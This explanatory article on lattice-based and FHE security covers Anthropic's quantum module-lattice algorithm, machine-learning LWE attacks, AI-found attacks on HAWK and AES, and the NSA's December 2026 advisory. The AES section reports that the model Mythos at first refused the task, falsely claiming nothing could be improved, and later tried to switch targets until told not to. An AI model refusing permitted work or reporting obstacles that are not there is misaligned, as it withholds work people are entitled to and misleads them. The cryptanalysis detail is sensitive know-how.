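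The approximation factor also protected ordinary encryption. A factor of 2^√n is 2^16 at n = 256, while the hidden vector in Kyber-512's lattice is only about ten times shorter than expected. FHE never had this protection. In the earlier example with degree 32,768 and an 881-bit modulus, the hidden vector is about 2^438 times shorter than expected, and 2^√n is only 2^181. Extending the algorithm to rank two with any factor comfortably below 2^438 would have broken that FHE scheme but not ML-KEM. The security of structured-lattice FHE against quantum computers had therefore come to depend almost entirely on the difference between rank one and rank two.

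*An LLL Algorithm for Module Lattices* (Lee, Pellet-Mary and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who can find short vectors in rank-2 modules can also find them at higher ranks. It also reduced the rank-2 case to solving CVP in one particular lattice for each ring, but nobody knew how to do that quickly.

A related problem, rank-2 module lattice isomorphism, can already be solved efficiently over some rings. The attacker gets two descriptions of the same lattice, one of them rotated, and has to find the rotation. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, extended an efficient attack to every ring whose defining polynomial has at least one real root. The attack doesn't apply to the rings in use, including HAWK's, because they are defined by X^n + 1 with n a power of two, which has no real roots. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses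 with Claude* (2026) reports weakening HAWK by other means.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 works on lattices built from polynomials modulo X^n + 1, where n is a power of two. ML-KEM and nearly all FHE use these polynomial rings. According to Root.cz, a research version of Claude found the algorithm, and Lean proofs support the main claims about it.

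The algorithm finds short vectors in module lattices of low rank, which is enough to solve some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the ring degree, k is the rank of the module lattice and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. The formula leaves out factors polynomial in the length of the input. If k stays fixed while n grows, the time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. If n stays fixed while k grows, the time is exponential in a polynomial of k.

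The algorithm is new in that it uses the ring structure at ranks above one. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that, for extremely large degrees, this makes a structured lattice easier to break than an unstructured one of similar size. The algorithm's success on a particular instance also depends heavily on the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank.

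The paper also covers integral lattices, in which the inner product of any two vectors is an integer. Plain LWE lattices are integral, so an efficient algorithm for every integral lattice would break plain LWE. Anthropic found no such attack, so this part of the result presumably needs some further condition.

"Quasi-polynomial" describes what happens as n grows without limit and can be misleading at practical sizes. The next table sets every hidden constant to one and uses base-2 logarithms.

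| Ring degree n | n^(log n) | 2^√n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^16 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^32 | 2^1,024 |
| 32,768 | 2^225 | 2^181 | 2^32,768 |
| 65,536 | 2^256 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^400 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,048,576 |

A quasi-polynomial algorithm eventually beats one that takes 2^√n steps, but in this comparison only once the degree passes 65,536. At the sizes people use, the constants determine which algorithm is faster, and those in Anthropic's algorithm are very large.

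A few hours before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told*, from the title alone, that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. Once the paper was out, he added a more cautious update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. In it, Aaronson pointed to the exponential dependence on rank and said the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence.

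### What the review group concluded

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 independent cryptographers, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Several of them received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and the smallest version of ML-DSA, the corresponding signature standard. They estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The best previously known attacks on ML-KEM-512 need around 2^140 classical operations.

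NPR reported this limit as at least 2^1000 qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. CIRG's figure is a number of operations, and a quantum computer can perform many operations on the same qubits. The attack is out of reach either way, but the distinction will matter if someone reduces the number of operations, because a small machine running for a long time is easier to imagine than one with that many qubits.

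CIRG argues that the attack matters because these schemes' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly with ring degree than people had believed. In the FHE tables, for example, doubling the degree from 32,768 to 65,536 with an 868-bit modulus raises security against the known attacks from 128 bits to more than 256. The same doubling raises (log n)², which controls the exponent of the new attack, only from 225 to 256, or by 14%.

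ML-KEM instead keeps n = 256 in all three versions and raises the module rank from 2 to 3 to 4. The new attack gets much slower as the rank increases. CIRG advises users of the standards to choose the highest security level they can support.

The group also considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and past experience supports this. When Ducas, Plançon and Wesolowski measured the hidden factors in the ideal-lattice algorithm two years after its publication, they also reduced them significantly. The first version of an algorithm is usually written to make the proof work, and few people had seen this attack before December. But getting from above 2^1000 to 2^140 means removing more than 860 bits, while eight years of better sieving exponents removed only 49 bits at β = 400. Tuning alone probably won't close that gap, so the attack would need a better dependence on rank.

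Anthropic reported lower long-term confidence in structured lattices and called the results "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future" (quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). That assessment seems about right for ML-KEM. The signal is somewhat stronger for FHE, because its parameters change in the direction in which the new attack scales well.

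### Classical attacks from a refuted hypothesis

CIRG also mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's work.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, while the best algorithms people had found take about 1.31^n, or 2^(0.39n). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a positive constant below which no algorithm can reduce the 0.39. Cryptographers and complexity theorists used the hypothesis widely. Its failure means that for any positive constant c, however small, some algorithm solves large enough problems in fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

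Such a result would help against structured lattices in particular, probably because testing a guessed secret takes fewer operations there. To use a 3-SAT algorithm, an attacker has to write this test as a list of conditions. For plain LWE, the test multiplies the secret by a random matrix. That takes n² multiplications, or about a billion at n = 32,768, and each one adds variables. The list then has far more variables than the secret has bits, so even a subexponential algorithm may be slower than trying every secret. For Ring-LWE, fast polynomial multiplication needs only about n log n operations, or half a million. The number of variables is much closer to the length of the secret, so a small saving in the exponent can still make the attack faster than trying every secret.

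Slightly subexponential attacks can exist for a long time without affecting any key in use. Plain LWE also has one, unrelated to the refuted hypothesis. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that a classical algorithm can distinguish LWE equations from random ones in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). In one version, the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors grow more slowly than any power of n. The algorithm combines vectors in stages to cancel some of their coordinates, much as BKW does, but it needs barely more than n equations.

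The speedup comes from the divisor ln ln n, which is 1.9 at n = 1,024 and 2.3 at n = 32,768. It hardly changes at practical sizes, so the hidden constant matters far more. Hu's proof requires independent random equations, so it does not directly cover Module-LWE. For plain LWE, the proof mainly rules out the claim that every attack in this range takes fully exponential time.

For a cryptographic box, a classical attack would be worse than an equally strong quantum one, because anyone with a recording could use it immediately. CIRG's assessment does not estimate how much computation the attacks on structured lattices would take at any real key size. The word "slightly" suggests that they don't yet compete with sieving.

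### How FHE parameters change the picture

FHE is most efficient with rank 1 and a very large ring. BGV, BFV and CKKS normally use degrees from 4,096 to 131,072, and doing more computation between bootstraps requires a larger ring. In Anthropic's formula, using rank 1 and a larger ring keeps poly(k) as small as it can be for LWE and increases only the quasi-polynomial part.

For a fixed rank, the new attack takes longer at n = 32,768 than at n = 256, so larger rings do not make FHE easier to break in absolute terms. Security against the known lattice attacks stays at 128 bits because designers increase the modulus along with the ring degree. To beat 128 bits at degree 32,768, the new attack would need a running time below n^(0.57 · log n).

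CIRG's assessment gives no running time for attacks on FHE parameters, and the ML-KEM figure can't be converted into one. Suppose the running time is n^(c · log n), where n is the ring degree and c depends only on the module rank. A running time above 2^1000 for ML-KEM-512 means that c is at least 15.6. The same c at degree 32,768 gives a running time above 2^3,500. But Ring-LWE has half the module rank of ML-KEM-512, so c could be much smaller. If c grows with the square of the rank, the lower bound at degree 32,768 falls to about 2^880. If c grows with the fifth power, the bound falls to about 2^110, which is too low to rule out any attack of interest.

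The formula ignores polynomial factors in the input length. A single FHE ring element at this size contains about 28 million bits, so each power of the input length would multiply the computation required by about 2^25. But FHE errors are also tiny compared with the modulus, and smaller errors can only help an attacker, who can always add more. A method that finds only moderately short vectors would fail against ML-KEM but might succeed against an FHE instance whose hidden vector is 2^438 times shorter than expected.

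A box built on Ring-LWE therefore needs a separate estimate, with k = 1, n = 32,768 and a modulus of almost 900 bits. The 2^1000 figure is reassuring about ML-KEM, but it is weaker evidence about FHE and is not a security level for BFV or CKKS.

### Which FHE schemes are exposed

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the result "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports him saying that the efficient FHE schemes, such as BFV and CKKS, are affected because they use Ring-LWE, while GSW on plain LWE is unaffected but very inefficient. He also urged researchers to develop replacements that don't use lattices.

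The same test covers the other main schemes:

| Scheme | Structured part | Usual ring degree | Does the new quantum attack apply in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFV, CKKS, BGV in its ring form | everything | 4,096 to 131,072 | yes |
| TFHE | bootstrapping keys | 512 to 2,048 | yes, through the keys |
| GSW in its original form | none | – | no |
| BGV in its plain LWE form | none | – | no |

"In principle" means that the scheme's problem belongs to the family the algorithm addresses. It doesn't mean that the algorithm beats lattice reduction on that problem, or that anyone has shown it to work at a particular modulus and error size.

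TFHE is on the list even though it encrypts data with plain LWE, because its bootstrapping keys encrypt the plain LWE secret under a structured key. Some versions of TFHE use rank 2 or 3 with a smaller ring, which should make the new attack harder, but no one has published a rule for how much harder.

FHE developers usually make their security guarantee conditional. In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) writes that the machine learns not a single bit of the data, "assuming you haven't cracked the cryptography". Before November 2026, an operator could treat that condition as nearly the same for every lattice scheme, because the best attacks ignored the ring structure. Now the condition covers two different assumptions, and the schemes that are fast enough to use rely on the less secure one.

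Buterin's word "inefficient" is accurate. With n = 1,024 and a 26-bit modulus, which the 2024 guidelines rate at 128 bits of security, a single encrypted bit takes up about 89 megabytes in the original GSW scheme and about 350 kilobytes in the ring version.

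## Cryptanalysis by AI systems

Saarinen separates two ways of using AI against ciphers. In the older one, researchers train a neural network on samples of a cipher's output until it can recover keys. In the newer one, a language model reads the literature, studies an algorithm and devises an attack on it, much as a human cryptanalyst would. Researchers have used the older method against LWE since 2022 but have broken only weakened instances. Language models began producing new attacks in 2026 and have already done far more damage, though not to plain LWE.

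### Networks trained on LWE samples

Emily Wenger and three colleagues published the first such attack, SALSA, in 2022. They took many LWE samples with the same secret and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict b from a. The attacker then uses the network's predictions to recover the secret. Suppose q = 100 and every entry of the secret is 0 or 1. Adding 50 to the first coefficient of a changes the correct b by 50 if the first secret entry is 1, and leaves b unchanged if that entry is 0. The attacker cannot choose the coefficients in real LWE samples, but can give the network both versions of a and compare its predictions. The predictions need only be somewhat better than chance, because the attacker can average over many pairs.

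SALSA worked up to dimension n = 128, for secrets with three nonzero entries. There are only 341,376 ways to place three 1s in 128 positions, so an attacker could have tried them all. SALSA also needed millions of samples, far more than an eavesdropper could expect to collect. Its successors start from about 4n samples, combine them in many ways and run BKZ on the combinations. The resulting samples have smaller coefficients but larger errors. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) lists the successors' results. PICANTE recovered secrets with 31 nonzero entries at n = 256, with a 23-bit modulus. VERDE recovered secrets with 63 nonzero entries at n = 512, with a 41-bit modulus, and FRESCA recovered secrets at n = 1,024, with a 50-bit modulus.

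At n = 512 with a 28-bit modulus, BKZ leaves the coefficients in the first 224 or so of the 512 columns at full size and shrinks the rest. Nolte and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and called the unshrunk columns "cruel" and the others "cool". Networks are bad at sums that wrap around the modulus several times, and all the earlier versions failed if more than three nonzero secret entries fell in the cruel columns. Nolte and colleagues also had an attack without a network, which tries every likely pattern of secret entries in the cruel columns and works out the entries in the cool columns statistically. It did about as well as the networks.

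Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit from three cruel entries to eight, mainly by training repeatedly on the same examples and using a better statistical method for the cool columns. The next table gives their best results. Its last column is a rough calculation from the primal attack's success condition, for a secret whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Dimension | Modulus, in bits | Cruel columns | Most nonzero entries recovered (0/1 secrets) | Same, for −1/0/1 secrets | Block size for an ordinary primal attack |
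|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 143 | 14 | 12 | about 175 |
| 256 | 20 | 34 | 70 | 55 | about 60 |
| 512 | 28 | 224 | 12 | 10 | about 115 |
| 512 | 41 | 46 | 75 | 75 | about 40 |

Ordinary lattice reduction should therefore easily solve the instances with the most impressive secrets, whether or not the secret is sparse. For comparison, the FHE parameter set at ring degree 32,768 with an 868-bit modulus needs a block size of 325. The results are also best cases. At n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus, Alfarano and colleagues expect to recover 38% of the 0/1 secrets that have 70 nonzero entries.

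FHE parameters are far beyond the reach of these attacks in every respect. The 2024 guidelines allow a 26-bit modulus at dimension 1,024, about half the length that FRESCA used at that dimension. An FHE secret of degree 32,768 with entries −1, 0 and 1 has nearly 22,000 nonzero entries. Even a very sparse secret, with 64 nonzero entries, would probably have about 32 in cruel columns if half the columns were cruel, four times as many as the best network can handle. Before any training, the attacker would also have to run BKZ on a lattice with tens of thousands of dimensions.

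The 2024 benchmark by Wenger and colleagues used parameters closer to those of a standardised scheme. At the dimension of Kyber-512, SALSA and the attack without a neural network recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, whereas real Kyber-512 secrets have about 350 nonzero entries. In 2025 the same group released the TAPAS datasets, which contain LWE samples preprocessed with BKZ, so that other machine learning researchers could try to improve the attack without running that step themselves.

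Alfarano and colleagues used about 42 million CPU hours on lattice reduction, or some 4,800 years on a single processor, while training a network took about five days on one graphics processor. Repeating the training examples helped a lot. For one test secret, doubling the total training data cut the number of guesses needed by nearly three quarters when each example appeared 50 times, but by less than 40% when each appeared once. Larger networks did not help in the range they tested. This line of work has improved the last step of an attack that still consists mainly of lattice reduction with BKZ, and threatening secrets that aren't sparse would take a quite different approach.

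### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme from 2022. Its signatures are only 555 bytes, and it doesn't need floating-point arithmetic. In May 2026, NIST moved it to the third round of a competition for new signature standards and asked for more analysis of its underlying problem. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that its model Mythos found.

HAWK's lattice is a rotated copy of the grid of all whole-number points in 2n dimensions. The public key gives the lengths and inner products of some long basis vectors but not their directions. An attacker who finds perpendicular vectors of length 1 has in effect found the secret key.

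The attack finds a symmetry of the grid, and a two-dimensional example shows why that helps. Let the secret basis vectors be v = (2, 1) and w = (3, 2). The public key then consists of the squared lengths 5 and 13 and the inner product 8. Swapping the two coordinates maps the grid to itself and preserves all lengths. In terms of v and w, the swap sends v to −4v + 3w and w to −5v + 4w. Now suppose that the attacker somehow learns these two formulas:

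1. Adding v to its image gives 3(w − v), so the swap leaves w − v unchanged.
2. Subtracting the image from v gives 5v − 3w, which the swap reverses.
3. Half the sum of w − v and 5v − 3w is 2v − w. From the public numbers, its squared length is 4·5 − 4·8 + 13 = 1, so it is one of the unit vectors.

The symmetry splits a two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that such a symmetry in HAWK likewise lets the attacker work in lattices of half the dimension. But some symmetries, such as multiplication by X, are public and don't help, and nobody knew how to find another. HAWK's designers had already amended their security assumption once to rule out further public symmetries.

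Mythos combined two well-known symmetries of the polynomial ring, each its own inverse. According to Saarinen, this makes the missing symmetry a shortest vector in a lattice of rank n that anyone can build from the public key. An older reduction by Léo Ducas then leaves the attacker with only polynomially many SVP computations in dimension n/2 + 1. HAWK's designers had based their key sizes on BKZ attacks on a lattice of rank 2n.

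For HAWK-256, the smallest version, that dimension is 129. The estimated work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, which matches the estimate for a single SVP computation in that dimension with a sieving exponent of 0.292. By the same rule, HAWK-512 would drop to about 2^75 before overheads. The attack still takes exponential time, and Anthropic considers the larger keys impractical to break. But restoring the original security would require doubling the key size, and small keys and signatures were much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers, who had known about the attack since June, withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, the day after publication.

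The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's usual prices for model access. Several copies of Mythos worked together, using Python, the algebra system Sage and a collection of published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another worked out how to use it, and the first agreed after they exchanged messages. The model then wrote code that ran the attack from start to finish.

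The person who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes the human contribution as mostly project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. The mathematical idea came from the model, but calling the work autonomous would be too strong, because someone still chose the target, built the system in which the copies worked and paid for it.

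People could have had the idea behind the attack. Ducas and Pulles, whose earlier results it uses, were both among HAWK's designers. Other researchers were also close. At a conference earlier in 2026, Cong Ling and colleagues had presented a method that might have reduced HAWK to a problem in dimension n, about twice the dimension that Mythos reached. Ling wrote to NIST's mailing list on 30 July that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis.

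### A polynomial-time attack that failed

A month earlier, Ling and three co-authors had claimed a much stronger attack on HAWK. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK: a Guessing Game* appeared on 25 June 2026 and argued that an ordinary computer could recover the key in polynomial time. The argument depended on four unproved assumptions from number theory, which the authors said they had not tested.

Saarinen tested them with AI models over the next few days. He gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours, and had the models turn the paper into working code in small steps, with tests for each. The attack makes random choices, forms an ideal from them, and starts again unless that ideal has a single generator. Every step in this loop takes polynomial time, so the attack's total running time depends on how often it restarts.

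The paper's fourth assumption put the chance of success at roughly 1/n or better. Number theorists sort ideals into classes, and only the ideals in one class have a single generator. At n = 8, the rings in Saarinen's experiment had about 242 classes on average, and 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. At n = 16, there were about 87,000 classes, and none of 51 attempts succeeded. Fifty-one attempts are too few to be conclusive on their own, but the number of classes grew by a factor of about 360 when n doubled, whereas a cubic running time would grow by a factor of 8. Saarinen concluded that the number of repetitions grows at least exponentially, and published this on 5 July. Ling later accepted that the assumption was invalid.

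This was a different use of AI from the HAWK attack. Saarinen directed the work throughout, and he says nobody can reliably get anything very advanced from a single prompt. He also had models from different companies check each other. The result matters for lattice cryptography because claimed breaks often depend on an assumption that is tedious to test, and a sceptic can now test it in a weekend if it has small cases that run on an ordinary computer. In August, Saarinen also asked a model to formalise Simon's quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The model could formalise the algorithm but not the proof, in which at least two lemmas looked wrong.

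Saarinen's experiments also produced an attack on challenges for McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The attack extends an existing method and solved a challenge labelled 252 bits in about six minutes on a laptop. When the contest closed in 2024, the highest challenge anyone had solved was labelled 83 bits. However, the labels measure the work a crude exhaustive search would take, and the attack works only for particular parameters.

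### AES and other ciphers

Anthropic's second result in July concerned AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. Earlier attacks had to try all 256 values of one unknown and look each up in a huge table. Mythos found a method, which it called a Möbius Bridge, for computing a table entry that doesn't depend on that unknown. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out, and it does not apply to the full ten rounds.

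Mythos made larger gains on less-studied targets. LEA is a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos found one that uses fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where the published attack needed more than 2^70 pairs. On the heavily studied SHA-1 hash function and Salsa20 cipher, it improved existing attacks by less than a factor of ten. Models seem to find less in targets that people have studied more, and LWE is closer to AES than to LEA in how much study it has received.

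The AES work also shows how easily a model can miss a result. At first, Mythos refused to engage, claiming that nobody could improve on the known attacks and that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. After an Anthropic researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, Mythos rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas. Later it tried to switch to another cipher and had to be told not to. It received three substantive messages, which offered encouragement or reminders of the goal but no mathematics, and it found the key idea three days after the last one.

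Mythos needed about a week to discover the improved attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct. The attacks on HAWK and LEA were easier to check because they can be run. Anthropic has since worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for measuring how well language models can attack them. Anthropic reports that a year earlier, models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

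### Factoring RSA-896

AI agents also helped factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. The new factorization was engineering on a known algorithm, though it sounds more alarming than the HAWK attack because RSA protects real systems. The algorithm, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990 and is the standard method for numbers of this size. Its asymptotic formula implies that an 896-bit number is only about seven times as hard to factor as an 829-bit one.

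A factor of seven is less than three bits of security. The HAWK attack removed 26 bits from the smallest version and removes more from larger ones, because it halves a dimension in the exponent. Similar engineering improvements could also speed up sieves and BKZ, but designers can offset them with slightly larger parameters. A new idea like the one behind the HAWK attack would be much harder to offset.

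### The undisclosed discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It advised operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that backed the move, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

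None of these statements named the systems. Most of what outsiders believe comes from the accompanying guidance, in which the NSA tells operators to look for several older methods, including all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521, and accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as temporary substitutes. Most key exchange and many signatures on the internet use elliptic curves, most commonly P-256 and Curve25519, which have 256-bit keys. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that curves of this size are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would pose no significant threat without a large quantum computer to run it.

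Mozilla says in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that it does not know the details but understands there has been a substantial classical advance against at least one widely used public-key system. Its engineers assume that a well-resourced state could now break such a system. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of being weaker than designed, but that he didn't know the details.

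Part of this has an innocent explanation. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports a reply by the cryptographer Adam Back, who pointed out that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015. P-256's absence from the new guidance is not news, then, and Google may just be following the guidance. This does not explain Mozilla's understanding that there has been a classical advance, or the NSA's statement that companies had reported something.

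The status of RSA is less clear. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to treat both RSA and elliptic curves as affected. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is unaffected. Wang himself suspects that AI systems have rediscovered a weakness the NSA already knew.

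A public result may be related. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an October preprint by researchers in Bochum that builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It presents a classical algorithm that attacks b-bit elliptic curves in time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). With the hidden constant set to one, the attack takes about 2^152 operations on a 256-bit curve, more than the 2^128 that the old methods need. The preprint gives no estimate for P-256, so it cannot by itself explain the warning. By 4 December, neither the companies nor the agencies had said publicly what the discoveries were.

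As far as anyone outside can tell, they do not concern lattices. Prince said that his briefing had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers, and the NSA still directs everyone to ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, both lattice schemes. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend them for its own country's secrets if it knew of a serious attack. This is some reassurance about Module-LWE at the standard parameters, but not about FHE parameters.

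The episode is less reassuring about how far public evidence can be trusted. thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made unpublished advances that led to the warnings. The companies had good reasons to keep these advances private while systems were being repaired. But someone who runs a cryptographic box and relies on the absence of published attacks may learn of a new attack well after it is found.

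### What AI has achieved against LWE

No AI system is publicly known to have broken plain LWE or lowered the estimated security of any recommended LWE parameter set against classical attack. Neural networks have recovered sparse secrets in small dimensions. Language models have helped prove how fast sieves run but have not made them faster. Their one new attack on LWE itself is Anthropic's quantum algorithm for some ring and module versions, and the algorithm is useless at practical key sizes.

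The HAWK attack does not carry over to LWE. It works because HAWK's lattice is a disguised copy of the whole-number grid, which has an enormous number of symmetries, and the disguise had to hide all of the useful ones. A random lattice of the kind in plain LWE almost certainly has no symmetry except reversing every vector, so a similar attack would have nothing to exploit. Ring and module lattices do have extra symmetries, such as multiplication by X, but these are public and designers already allow for them. HAWK's problem was also much newer than LWE, and far fewer people had worked on it.

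Valsorda has some confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA because AI companies are examining them and have found nothing better than the quantum algorithm. But Anthropic's announcement does not mention FHE, where sparse secrets and very large moduli would give a model other weaknesses to try. A failed search can also mislead, as it did when Mythos first reported that it could find nothing new in AES.

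## How much a far more capable cryptanalyst could gain

A far more capable cryptanalyst could find an attack on LWE that people have overlooked, if one exists. For any parameter set, the fastest possible attack has a fixed running time that doesn't depend on who is looking for it. For a set rated at 128 bits, that time could be 2^127 operations or 2^40, and nobody has proved what it is.

In one sense, people already have an attack whose running time is within a constant factor of the fastest. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs every possible program in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and checks each output. Checking an LWE secret is easy, so if some program of k bits finds the secret in T steps, Levin's procedure finds it in about 2^k · T steps. For a program of 10,000 bits, roughly half a page of text, the constant is 2^10,000. A better cryptanalyst could find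 the right program after trying far fewer of the others.

The lower bounds that researchers can prove on computation are far weaker than cryptography needs. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a record by proving that a particular function of N input bits needs a circuit of about 3.1N logic gates. One Ring-LWE sample at degree 32,768 with an 868-bit modulus contains about 57 million bits. Even if someone proved an equally strong bound for Ring-LWE, it would rule out only attacks that use fewer than about 2^27 gates.

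### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, one of which must be ours. They differ in how hard NP problems are and in what cryptographers can do with that hardness.

| World | What is true there | LWE at encryption parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | easy |
| Heuristica | some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but random instances are easy | easy |
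| Pessiland | random instances can be hard, but nobody can generate them together with their answers | easy |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, and so do ciphers and signatures, but not public-key encryption | easy |
| Cryptomania | public-key encryption exists | possibly hard |

LWE belongs in the last row because Regev's scheme turns it into public-key encryption. If LWE is hard at those parameters, we live in Cryptomania. We could still live there if LWE were easy, as long as some other public-key problem were hard. By Regev's reduction, we could rule out the first four worlds if GapSVP, at the right approximation factor, were hard in the worst case for quantum computers.

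A box could not work in Minicrypt, even though its operator holds both keys and does not need others to encrypt with a public key. In 2011 Ron Rothblum showed how to turn any secret-key homomorphic scheme with compact ciphertexts into a public-key one. The key holder publishes some encrypted bits, and other people encrypt by combining them, much as in Regev's scheme. If AI systems broke all public-key encryption but left AES and hash functions intact, no FHE scheme would be secure, not even a secret-key one.

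The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thinks AI cryptanalysis has arrived at an ideal time, while standards bodies are still comparing new schemes, unless AI undermines every hard problem or we live in Minicrypt. That view is reasonable for people choosing a standard, but less comforting for anyone whose ciphertexts someone else has already stored.

The five worlds also don't determine how secure particular key sizes are. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficient the resulting algorithms were. An attack on LWE that took n^100 steps would be polynomial, but at n = 1,024 it would take 2^1000 steps. Conversely, even if LWE were exponentially hard, an attack could still break a 128-bit parameter set within hours.

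### What a better attack would do to key sizes

If a designer ignores all overhead and relies on the sieve alone, as core-SVP does, then 128-bit security requires a block size of β = 438 at an exponent of 0.292. The next table replaces today's sieve with faster ways to solve SVP in dimension β. The fourth column shows how much the dimension n must grow to restore 128 bits if the modulus stays the same, using the earlier rule that log δ is about log q / (4n). The last column scales up the size of one encrypted bit in the original GSW scheme, which starts at 89 megabytes and grows with n².

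| Time to solve SVP | Bits left at β = 438 | β needed for 128 bits | Growth in n | GSW, per encrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(0.292β), today | 128 | 438 | none | 89 MB |
| 2^(0.257β) | 113 | 498 | 1.09 times | 107 MB |
| 2^(0.2β) | 88 | 640 | 1.31 times | 150 MB |
| today's sieve in dimension β/2 | 64 | 877 | 1.65 times | 240 MB |
| 2^(4√β), subexponential | 84 | 1,024 | 1.86 times | 310 MB |
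| β^(log β), quasi-polynomial | 77 | 2,545 | 3.8 times | 1.3 GB |
| 2^√β, subexponential | 21 | 16,384 | 18 times | 28 GB |

A machine that performs 10^20 operations a second would need about three million years for 113 bits of work, about a month for 88 bits, and less than a second for 64 bits.

The exponent 0.257 comes from a known quantum sieve. Fernandez stresses that this figure and the classical 0.292 are estimates for particular algorithms, not lower bounds on all attacks. Reaching an exponent of 0.2 would require a method that doesn't need the long list of vectors used by sieves that combine two vectors at a time. Those sieves have to store about 2^(0.2075β) vectors, which is 2^91 at this block size. Writing that list alone takes longer than the whole attack in the 0.2 row, so a faster way to find close pairs of vectors would not be enough.

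The HAWK attack actually halved the dimension. For LWE, halving the dimension n would reduce security more than halving the block size β. At a fixed large modulus, halving n would lower the block size to about 149 and leave only 44 bits of security. Doubling n would restore the lost security in either case.

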